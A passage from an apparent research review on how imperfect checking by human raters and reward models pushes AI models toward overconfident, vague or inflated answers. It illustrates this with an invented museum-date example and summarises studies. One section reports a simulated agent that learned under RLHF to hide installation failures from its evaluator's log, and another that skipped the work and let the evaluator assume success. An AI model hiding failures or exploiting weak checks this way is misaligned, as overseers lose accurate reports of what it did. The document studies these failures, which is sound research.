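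Even a speaker who wants to help can learn to say false things if it is rewarded for something other than giving the listener accurate beliefs. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) simulates a game in which a listener picks one of three objects. Each object's value depends on its color and shape, and the speaker can send one message about the value of one feature. Speakers who aimed to give the listener accurate beliefs always told the truth. Those who aimed to get the listener to choose well told the truth only 33% or 36% of the time, depending on how a good choice was defined. If the best object was a circle, for example, such a speaker might exaggerate the value of circles.

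The false messages more than doubled what the listener earned on the choice at hand, from 0.54 points to between 1.18 and 1.28. On other sets of objects, listeners with the same false beliefs earned slightly less than listeners with true ones, 0.49 to 0.52 points against 0.54. The simulated listeners believed everything they heard, so the percentages are weak evidence about human conversation. Still, the speakers sent false messages without aiming to harm the listener.

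### How checking changes the best answer

A small invented example shows how approval can favor either specific or vague answers. Suppose a grader gives 3 points for a year, 2 for a decade and 1 for a half-century, even if the answer is wrong, and takes off 10 points for an error that she catches. Let $q$ be the chance that she catches an error, and $p$ the chance that the answer is right. The expected score is

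$$\text{points for detail} - 10\,q\,(1-p)$$

As in the earlier guessing example, the assistant has a 0.40 chance of being right about the year, 0.80 about the decade and 0.97 about the half-century. The last two rows of the table add a hedged year, on the assumption that a hedge halves the penalty for a caught error but loses some points because the grader dislikes it.

| Answer | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.2$ | $q=0.4$ | $q=0.7$ |
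|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| "The 1920s" | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| "The first half of the century" | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| "I think 1923", hedge costs 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.90 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| "I think 1923", hedge costs 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

Without hedges, the year scores highest when $q$ is below 0.25, the decade from there to about 0.59, and the half-century above that. At $q=0$ the score doesn't depend on the assistant's chance of being right, so a made-up year scores as high as a remembered one. In Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, by contrast, a false guess is worth nothing whether or not anyone notices.

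The score depends on the product of $q$ and the penalty. A grader who catches every error and takes off 2 points for each creates the same incentives as one who catches a fifth of them and takes off 10. We therefore can't tell from precise wrong answers alone whether the graders missed errors or penalized them lightly.

If the penalty for hedging is 0.5, the hedged year is best for any $q$ between 1/6 and 0.5. If the penalty is above 0.75, for example 1.5, the hedged year is never best. For $q$ between 0.25 and 0.5, the best answer is then the decade, which conveys the uncertainty through a less specific date instead of a hedge. For $q$ between 1/6 and 0.25, it is the plain year, which conveys no uncertainty. The same dislike of hedges can therefore make an assistant vaguer or more overconfident, depending on how much checking there is.

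These ranges assume that the assistant can hedge only the year. If it could also hedge the decade at a penalty of 0.5, "I think it was the 1920s" would be best from 0.5 to about 0.71, and the plain decade would never be the sole best answer. At a penalty of 1.5, neither hedge is ever best.

In this example, the assistant's estimate of its chance of being right is exactly correct, but its wording is overconfident when it answers "1923" without a hedge. DeVilling similarly says that a model with accurate internal probabilities can still mislead people by stating every answer flatly.

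Training also produces a mix of answers around these thresholds, rather than a clean switch from one to another. Suppose the points are on the Bradley–Terry scale, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the three plain answers equally often. At $q=0.2$, the optimal model answers "1923" 88% of the time and "the 1920s" 12% of the time.

### What the example predicts

If the mechanism is right, better checking should make answers to uncertain questions less specific. Hedging should increase and then decrease as checking improves, because the best answer changes from a plain year to a hedged year and then to a less specific period. Checking should matter much less on questions the assistant can answer reliably. For example, if its chance of being right is 0.95 for the year, 0.99 for the decade and 1 for the half-century, the plain year is the best answer at every $q$.

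If graders tolerate hedges less, hedging should decrease under both light and moderate checking, but specificity should decrease only under moderate checking. To test this, researchers would need to vary the amount of checking and the penalty for hedging separately, on questions of known difficulty.

Rising rewards don't show whether answers are being checked well enough. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied training in which a program, rather than a person, accepts or rejects answers. They proved that wrong answers the program accepts can't be detected from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if those answers were right.

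In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to a rule, but the program that graded its answers checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier part wrong. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

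This suggests that partial checking can help a lot, although the audits never made mistakes and the correction was more elaborate than a larger penalty. The model could also learn to do the task properly, but an assistant that doesn't know when a museum opened can't become more accurate about the year just because graders check more carefully. It has to hedge, give a less specific answer or decline.

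The assumption of a single $q$ is probably the example's weakest point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning. If a model can learn to get certain wrong answers past the checker, those answers do more damage, and can stall or ruin training even if they are rare at first.

Suppose graders catch 70% of errors about famous museums and 10% about obscure ones, and half the questions are of each kind. The average $q$ is then 0.4, and the best plain answer at that value is the decade. But an assistant that can tell the two kinds of museum apart scores best by giving the half-century for famous museums and the exact year for obscure ones, where graders catch fewer mistakes. In practice, assistants know more about famous museums, which would favor more specific answers about those and vaguer answers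 about obscure ones.

### When graders see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a more general treatment of graders with incomplete information. In their model, the assistant's behavior has a true value $G$, but the grader sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value that the behavior appears to have. Standard RLHF maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the gap between appearance and reality gives two kinds of error:

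$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained assistant with one that behaves as well as possible. $E^+$ is how much the grader overestimates an assistant's behavior, and $E^-$ is how much she underestimates it. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained assistant has a higher average $E^+$ and its behavior looks better to the grader. In *overjustification*, it has a lower average $E^-$ but its behavior is worse. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

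"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent also suppresses the error message. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure, so she values the outcome at −2 on average, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

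If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that hides failures appears to get an average reward of 4.5 but actually gets 3. An agent that leaves the error messages visible has an apparent and actual average reward of 3.5. In tests with a simulated evaluator, standard RLHF taught the agent to hide the messages. With these numbers, hiding them would stop raising the agent's apparent reward only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a log with no error messages meant a hidden failure.

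The museum answers fit the same definition. Under the invented scoring rule, if every error counts, naming the half-century is worth the most, at 0.7 points, while naming the year is worth −3. But if graders catch only a fifth of errors and treat all other answers as right, the year appears to be worth 1.8 points and the half-century 0.94. Switching from the half-century to the year raises the average overestimate from 0.24 to 4.8 points.

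Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The advisor learns more, but they have no time to plan what to do next. In a second software example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on long logs, which the evaluator dislikes reading. When the simulated evaluator gave only a 10% chance that a log with no message meant success, the agent learned to produce the long logs. At 90%, the agent learned to skip the installation and let the evaluator assume it had worked.

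An assistant could overjustify by giving an exact date and describing its sources to someone who only wanted the century. In the Rational Speech Acts model, a coarse answer can make a speaker seem ignorant, so extra detail may protect the assistant's score even when it wastes the reader's time.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the grader sees. If the behavior that scores highest under RLHF is not truly best, and the truly best behavior does not score highest under RLHF, then the highest-scoring behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent value minus true value equals the overestimate $E^+$ minus the underestimate $E^-$. The highest-scoring behavior looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so it has a larger gap between apparent and true value. It must therefore have a larger overestimate, a smaller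 underestimate or both. The result extends to DPO, because DPO learns from the same judgements.

Making graders more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. In one version of the CUDA example, the installation had only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should have stopped after the drivers. But the evaluator was 90% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure, and the agent learned to attempt the installation openly to avoid suspicion.

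Accounting for what the grader believed would be a better remedy, if it were practical. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the agent learned the best behavior in three. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea to people who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a proof that is too hard for them. This is closer to the museum case, where the grader sees the whole answer but doesn't know the date. The work is theoretical, and applying it would require a good model of what each grader believed.

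### Repeated use and reputation

All these models reward one answer or one task at a time. Nguyen notes that a reward model predicts a person's immediate judgement and leaves out what happens when the person acts on the answer. Someone who prints the wrong year on a museum leaflet may discover the mistake months after the answer was graded.

Speakers can become more truthful when they consider more possible objects. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, speakers chose a message with either three or all nine possible objects in mind. Considering all nine raised the share of true messages from 33% to 44% for speakers who wanted the listener to pick the single best object, and from 36% to 53% for speakers who cared about the average value of the listener's choice. The second group told the truth every time if they always sent the best available message. The simulations covered only single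 rounds, so listeners had no chance to learn that a speaker was unreliable.

Real listeners can also discount what they hear. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects a speaker is trying to persuade. If the speaker offers only weak evidence, the listener infers that the speaker has nothing stronger, and the argument can backfire. A grader who expected assistants to bluff could be similarly wary of an exact date without a source.

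Knowing an assistant's record could even substitute for checking its answers. Lang and colleagues show that if a grader knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, the gap between apparent and true value would vanish on average. In the museum example, a grader who knew how often each kind of answer was right could take 6 points off every answer that names a year, 2 off every decade and 0.3 off every half-century without looking anything up. The half-century would then score highest, at 0.7 points, even if she never caught an error. A grader comparing two answers from an unfamiliar model has no such record, and if she can't check the date, she has to judge by how the answers read.

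## What human readers reward

A grader who can't check a date can still respond to an answer's wording and level of detail. Psychologists and linguists studied how people respond to both when listening to other people before anyone tested this with AI answers. In some of their experiments, even readers who already knew the right answer didn't always choose it.

### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

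Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. One question, described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants learned that the correct number was 159 and then chose the better of two estimates, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety percent preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the correct number.

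To explain such choices, Yaniv and Foster measure an error against the precision that the speaker claimed. If $t$ is the true number, $m$ the middle of the range and $g$ its width, the normalized error is $|t-m|/g$. Someone who says "130–132" has a normalized error of 14, while someone who says "120–140" has one of about 1.5, even though the two ranges miss by similar amounts. Readers also dislike wide ranges for being uninformative, and the model adds the two dislikes together. If the logarithm of the width stands for how uninformative a range is, a reader's dissatisfaction is

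$$L = \frac{|t-m|}{g} + a \ln g$$

where $a$ is how much the reader cares about informativeness.

| Range | Distance from its middle to 159 | Normalized error | $\ln g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "140–150" | 14 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| "50–300" | 16 | 0.06 | 5.52 |

On these numbers, the narrow range is better whenever $a$ is above about 0.42. But narrowness doesn't make up for every error, so "100–110" would lose to "50–300" unless $a$ were above about 1.7. One weakness of the example is that the middle of the narrow range is slightly closer to the truth, so participants who ignored width and compared the middles would have made the same choice.

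The 1997 studies give a rough estimate of $a$ from the speaker's side. Three groups of about 44 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges. The first group picked from ready-made scales, such as decades or centuries, as if a friend had asked. The second was asked for ranges they were 95% sure of, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. Their typical errors were 0.70, 1.08 and 0.71 times the width of their ranges. Under the formula, a speaker who expects an error of size $E$ does best with a range of width $E/a$, so these ratios suggest that $a is roughly 0.7 to 1.1$. That is high enough to favor "140–150", though overconfidence may partly explain why the ranges were so narrow.

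A reader who doesn't know the true number can't work out the first term of the formula. If only the second term counted, readers would always prefer the narrowest range, but they accept wider ranges than that, at least when the question is about the future.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain events

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received forecasts of events whose outcomes nobody could yet look up, such as upcoming games. Participants then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. In the sports studies, the advice drew on betting-market data, so it was always reasonable, and only the adviser's wording varied. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording.

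| Advice | Ratings compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "There is a 57 percent chance the Cubs will win" | Same or higher |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Same or higher |
| A range for the total score, such as 197 to 217 points | Same or higher |

Participants penalized an adviser who expressed doubt about their own judgement, but had no objection to advisers who described an event as uncertain without doubting themselves. When they had to pick one of two advisers, most picked the one whose advice included uncertainty. However, they disliked the word "probably" when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

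People will also act on uncertain advice when they have something to gain from a good forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 further incentivized studies, with 17,615 participants, in which people could use an adviser's numerical forecast or keep their own. Adding a confidence interval to the adviser's forecast usually made people more likely to use it.

A range is less specific than an exact figure, so these results count against the idea that readers always reward the more specific answer. But they may not apply to the museum example. Even a good forecaster can't know the score in advance, whereas the museum's opening year is a settled fact, and an adviser who gives only a decade has shown that they don't know it. Rude (2023) predicted in a talk that experts would be more credible when they gave exact figures on knowable questions and ranges on random ones.

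Readers also differ in how they judge confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflection disappeared when the situation was highly certain, which again suggests that readers reward a modest tone less on questions with a definite answer.

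### What a precise number suggests about a speaker

Precision can make a speaker seem more competent before anyone has checked the number. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, compared three ways of giving the length of a train journey: "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" and "about fifty minutes". Participants read a short scene in which a speaker used one of these forms, then rated the speaker on ten seven-point scales. The ratings fell into three groups. Status covered traits such as intelligence and confidence, solidarity covered traits such as friendliness, and the third group consisted of "pedantic" and "uptight". The first experiment, with 155 participants after exclusions, gave these averages:

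| | "Forty-nine" | "Fifty" | "About fifty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 5.01 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Solidarity | 4.37 | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| Pedantic and uptight | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.10 |

The differences are small, but a second experiment with 810 participants found the same pattern, with status averages of 5.16, 5.06 and 4.90. Neither experiment found a significant overall difference in status between speakers who said "forty-nine" and speakers who said "fifty". Speakers lost status when they added the word "about". Drawing attention to an approximation seems to lower a speaker's status more than rounding the number does. This resembles the result for advisers, who lost credit for saying they were unsure but not for giving a range.

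The setting also matters. In the first experiment, speakers testifying in court were rated clearly higher in status when they gave an exact number rather than a round one, 5.13 to 4.74. Among colleagues getting to know each other, the exact number had no advantage, 4.93 to 4.95. The second experiment did not reproduce that contrast, but exact numbers scored higher than round ones, 5.23 to 4.98, when the speaker was trying to persuade someone. Grading factual answers is probably more like hearing testimony than getting to know a colleague, and a grader has little reason to care whether an assistant seems uptight.

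### Errors that readers miss in a confident answer

Tone can also affect whether readers notice an error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by that year's language models. In a first experiment with 900 answers, one group looked for ten kinds of error and a separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less.

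That experiment deliberately included some answers to a different prompt, which workers rightly marked as irrelevant. Workers also marked these answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form an overall impression first and then judge individual errors in light of it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

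| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. In the checking model, where $q$ is the chance that a grader catches an error, a fall in $q$ from 0.57 to 0.09 would change the best answer about the museum from the decade to the exact year. The last column is only a rough estimate of $q$, because crowdworkers sometimes mark true statements as errors. The researchers' figures are also imprecise, because they checked only about 60 answers for each tone. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes from roughly eight answers.

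The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. One cautious model answered a request for a sloe gin recipe with a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and a general account of how distillers make ordinary gin. A worker who marks that answer down may dislike the uncertain tone or may have wanted the recipe. Separating these two reasons would require matched pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

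The same problem affects the study's best-known figure, a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and ratings of overall quality across all the answers. Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell which way the influence runs, since good answers may come across as assertive. This is more likely because the study asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a persuasive answer is hard to distinguish from a good one. The error table is better evidence because the researchers could compare what readers believed with what was true.

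Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The evidence is weak because the two models had different starting points and Cohere had also used preference scores, though in a different way. But the comparison does suggest that an answer can earn a high rating without sounding as assertive.

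### Plain statements, certainty markers and hedges

Both a plain statement ("It's Nouakchott") and one with a certainty marker ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") can sound confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied these two forms and hedges separately, looking at readers' decisions, training data, a reward model and finished assistants.

Nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, all available in 2023, first answered 284 multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, they used certainty markers or hedges in at most 5% of answers. When the prompts asked for reasoning or an expression of certainty, certainty markers appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Answers with certainty markers were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers, so the markers carried some information, but an expression of certainty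 was not a reliable sign that an answer was right.

Next, 25 people played a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. They saw a question about an obscure capital city and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". They decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later.

| Opening of the reply | Share of the time people relied on it |
|---|---|
| All certainty markers | 89.4% |
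| All plain statements | 86.3% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| All hedges | 9.5% |

Readers treated a plain statement as a confident one, so an assistant gains almost nothing by adding "I'm certain". The average for hedges is low partly because most hedges on the list were emphatic, following an admission of doubt with "maybe". "I think", the hedge in the museum example, scored far higher. People relied on "I'm pretty sure" only about half the time, even though its literal meaning is fairly certain. Zhou and colleagues found that readers disagreed most about wording in this middle range. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) likewise notes large differences in what people mean by "very confident".

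Players may like an answer without relying on it. A player who looks up the capital after reading "I'm not sure" has used the hedge as intended, and may be grateful for it. Hedges were useful in another version of the game, where players saw complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When Marvin used certainty markers only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

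Misplaced certainty lowered players' scores even after it stopped. In one version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty markers during the first 20 rounds. Players scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, even though the markers were accurate by then. When Marvin instead hedged on five right answers, players scored 66% at first but recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 players, and few users of a real assistant learn straight away whether every answer was right.

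Zhou and colleagues examined raters' preferences in four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Certainty markers were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%, which suggests that raters were not rewarding displays of certainty. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than either hedged answers or answers with certainty markers. They chose hedged answers 8% less often than answers with certainty markers.

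If "9% more often" means a 54.5-to-45.5 split, it is close to the hypothetical 55-to-45 split that nearly eliminated hedging at a $\beta$ of 0.05. If it means that plain answers won 1.09 times as often as hedged ones, the split is 52 to 48, and the same training would cut hedging from 30% of answers to about 7%. Both calculations assume that the answers were otherwise equal, which is doubtful. Models tend to hedge when they know less, as the 32% accuracy of hedged answers suggests, so raters may have rejected some of them for being wrong.

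The reward model's scores were much more lopsided than the raters' choices. Plain statements averaged 4.03, certainty markers 0.82 and hedges −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged answers means the plain one should win more than 99% of comparisons. However, as in the first trivia game, the test used only opening words such as "I think it's", with no capital city after them, and a reward model trained on complete answers may score such fragments erratically.

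### Why certainty markers can spread without being popular

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, used more hedges than certainty markers when the prompt encouraged them to use either. After RLHF, models used more certainty markers than hedges. In the GPT-3 family, the version trained only on example answers still used more hedges, which suggests that RLHF caused the change. For LLaMA-2, they compared the base models only with versions that had been through both training on example answers and RLHF, so that comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

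The reversal is surprising because raters in the datasets showed no liking for certainty markers. The likely explanation is that the prompts ruled out the most popular option, a plain answer. Both the raters and the reward model favored plain answers, and the models of 2023 nearly always gave them when they had no instruction about certainty. A prompt that asks for an expression of certainty leaves a choice between certainty markers and hedges, and the reward model prefers the markers because hedges are even less popular.

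If readers dislike hedges, we should therefore expect mostly plain answers, with certainty markers when the prompt calls for them. If readers liked certainty, we would expect assistants to say how sure they are without being asked. In the first case, counting only certainty markers would miss most of the overconfidence, because readers took unmarked answers as certain. None of this shows how specific the answers were.

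### Newer experiments with AI answers

More recent experiments also suggest that plain wording serves an assistant at least as well as emphatic certainty. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI answers. Each of 304 participants judged 24 factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Sparse responses had one fact and one citation, while detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. Both kinds came in three versions, which were hedged, neutral or worded with certainty markers.

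Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed people's beliefs most. Certainty markers also moved beliefs toward the AI's position but were less effective at getting people to switch sides. Hedged responses more often moved people away from the AI's view, perhaps because the hedges reduced their trust.

"Detail" in this experiment means supporting material. An answer that names Rio de Janeiro as the host of the 2016 Olympics is equally specific with one citation or three. The result shows that readers value evidence, and possibly length, but not whether they prefer a more specific answer, such as a year rather than a decade. Every response to a factual claim was correct, so the experiment can't show whether invented detail would have been equally persuasive.

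Whether a hedge helps depends on whether the answer it marks is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people who could accept or reject what an AI partner told them. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed. They then let the system hedge according to its own estimate of uncertainty, which picked out a wrong turn 69% of the time. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the correct turns it hedged, but only from 57% to 41% on the wrong turns it hedged. The comparisons with self-placed hedges were not statistically significant, so the sizes are uncertain, but they illustrate how an assistant that is poor at detecting its own errors can make people less likely to accept its correct answers by hedging them. A grader who sees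 many such hedges has some reason to mark hedging down.

An assistant can also decline to answer, which is less informative than even the vaguest date. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges containing correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in October 2025. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers came in between, even though participants rated them less accurate than correct ones.

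On average, people here noticed that something was wrong with the false answers but still preferred them to no answer, unlike the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers. In the checking model, this means the penalty for a suspected error was smaller than the penalty for not answering. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusing some questions makes an assistant's other answers more credible, since readers might take refusals as a sign of care. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. Declining to guess therefore counts against an assistant immediately and doesn't make its other answers more credible. The experiment didn't include hedged or deliberately vague answers, so it leaves open whether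 people would have preferred "the early twentieth century" to a wrong year.

### What paid raters can show

Most participants in the AI experiments were paid strangers who had no use for the answers. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for a list of possible faults. It isn't surprising that they missed errors at that speed. Someone who needed the date to plan an exhibition for the museum's centenary would probably check it more carefully.

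Zhou and colleagues told their players that scores in the game would not affect their pay, and recruited only English speakers in the United States. They warn that people with real stakes, or from cultures with different habits of hedging, might respond differently. Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they preserve what users type next and mostly omit users' private beliefs and later decisions. For example, a user who says thank you and leaves may have believed a wrong date or gone to check it.

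Hurried raters are a reasonable group to study for predicting what preference training will reward, because developers often train on the choices of people doing similar work.

Raters' standards also depend on the task the developer sets. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups of workers, one of which had just searched the same answers for errors. Nearly every type of error correlated more strongly with the overall score in that group. A developer could therefore make raters care more about accuracy by having them look for mistakes before they choose, although a worker who misses a wrong date will still reward it.

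## What reward models and AI judges reward

During training, an assistant produces far more answers than people can read, so a reward model or an AI judge grades most of them. The assistant learns to write the kinds of answers these graders score highly. The graders are easier to test than people because researchers can give them thousands of rewritten answers at little cost.

### Changing one feature at a time

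To test whether a reward model favors hedged answers, researchers use matched pairs, two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. Comparing average scores for hedged and plain answers across a large collection would be misleading. Hedged answers are more often wrong, so a penalty for errors would look like a penalty for hedging.

A language model usually writes the second version, and it tends to make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they had told it to change. They showed the effect with movie reviews and a feature that shouldn't matter to a reward model, whether the review starts with a vowel. They put typos only into reviews that did. One review got these scores:

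| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points, when really the typos do. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the answer twice, once to remove the feature and once to restore it, and compare the two rewrites:

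$$\delta = R(y_{\text{removed, then restored}}) - R(y_{\text{removed}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $y$ is an answer that originally had the feature. If an answer lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. Neither rewrite has the original's typos, so typos don't affect $\delta$, and its average over many answers estimates the feature's effect on the reward. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite fell further below zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

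The cancellation assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and that the reward for those changes simply adds to the reward for the feature. Typos meet the first assumption because GPT-4o fixes them every time, but other side effects may not.

Hedges are easier to test than vagueness. A researcher can put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer without using a language model or changing the rest of the answer. Making an answer vaguer means rewriting its content, so the evidence about vagueness is messier.

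### Broad overviews against detailed answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

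The vagueness test used 78 questions that people had written about research on language processing, plus 22 similar ones from a language model. The researchers chose scientific questions because good answers to them have to be detailed. Crowdworkers couldn't be expected to judge such answers, so three of the paper's authors judged them.

The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. The AI judges also disagreed with humans most on vagueness and length. Across all five features, the average disagreement was 39.4%.

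People sometimes shared the reward models' strong preferences. The models favored lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, so the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The models were close to neutral on jargon, favoring it in 47.5% of pairs, but people favored it in only 20.9%.

The three authors knew what they were testing for when they judged the vague answers. They agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did on any other feature, which suggests that the differences were easy to see. But experts may also want more depth than a newcomer who asks the same question.

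The definition of vagueness is a bigger difficulty. For the vague answers, GPT-4o was told to write "an overview that sounds comprehensive" and touch briefly on many aspects of the topic. For the specific answers, it was told to pick the most relevant aspect and go deeper, at about the same length. The comparison was therefore between many broad claims and a few specific ones. In the published example, the question is how researchers have studied systems that ask clarifying questions. The specific answer discusses what BERT and GPT models contributed, while the vague answer goes through data, technology, evaluation, applications and challenges, each under its own label.

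A reward model may score the second answer higher because of its breadth, its list of labels or its lack of detail. Double rewriting can't separate these causes, because the first rewrite adds breadth along with vagueness and the second removes both. The result shows that reward models often score a broad overview above a deeper answer of similar length. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would score "the early twentieth century" above "1923", where both answers make one claim about one thing.

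### Training data and counterexamples

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from it and looked at those where only one answer had a given feature. Graders had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The researchers identify lists and jargon as favored in this data, but not vagueness, so the reward models' preference for broad overviews is harder to trace to the graders' choices.

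On the matched pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. That may be right, but counting pairs exaggerates how strong the preferences are. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 54.4-to-45.6 preference for jargon is a reward gap of 0.18. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would add 0.18 to every answer with jargon, so it would score the jargon version higher in every perfectly matched pair. The share of pairs in which the version with a feature scores higher measures how consistently a reward model favors that feature, but how strongly training pushes the assistant toward it depends on the size of the gap.

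To correct the reward models, the researchers trained them further on counterexamples. For vagueness, they took pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. Training on a thousand such pairs reduced the models' disagreement with people on vagueness by 22.8 points.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models favored it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
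|---|---|---|---|
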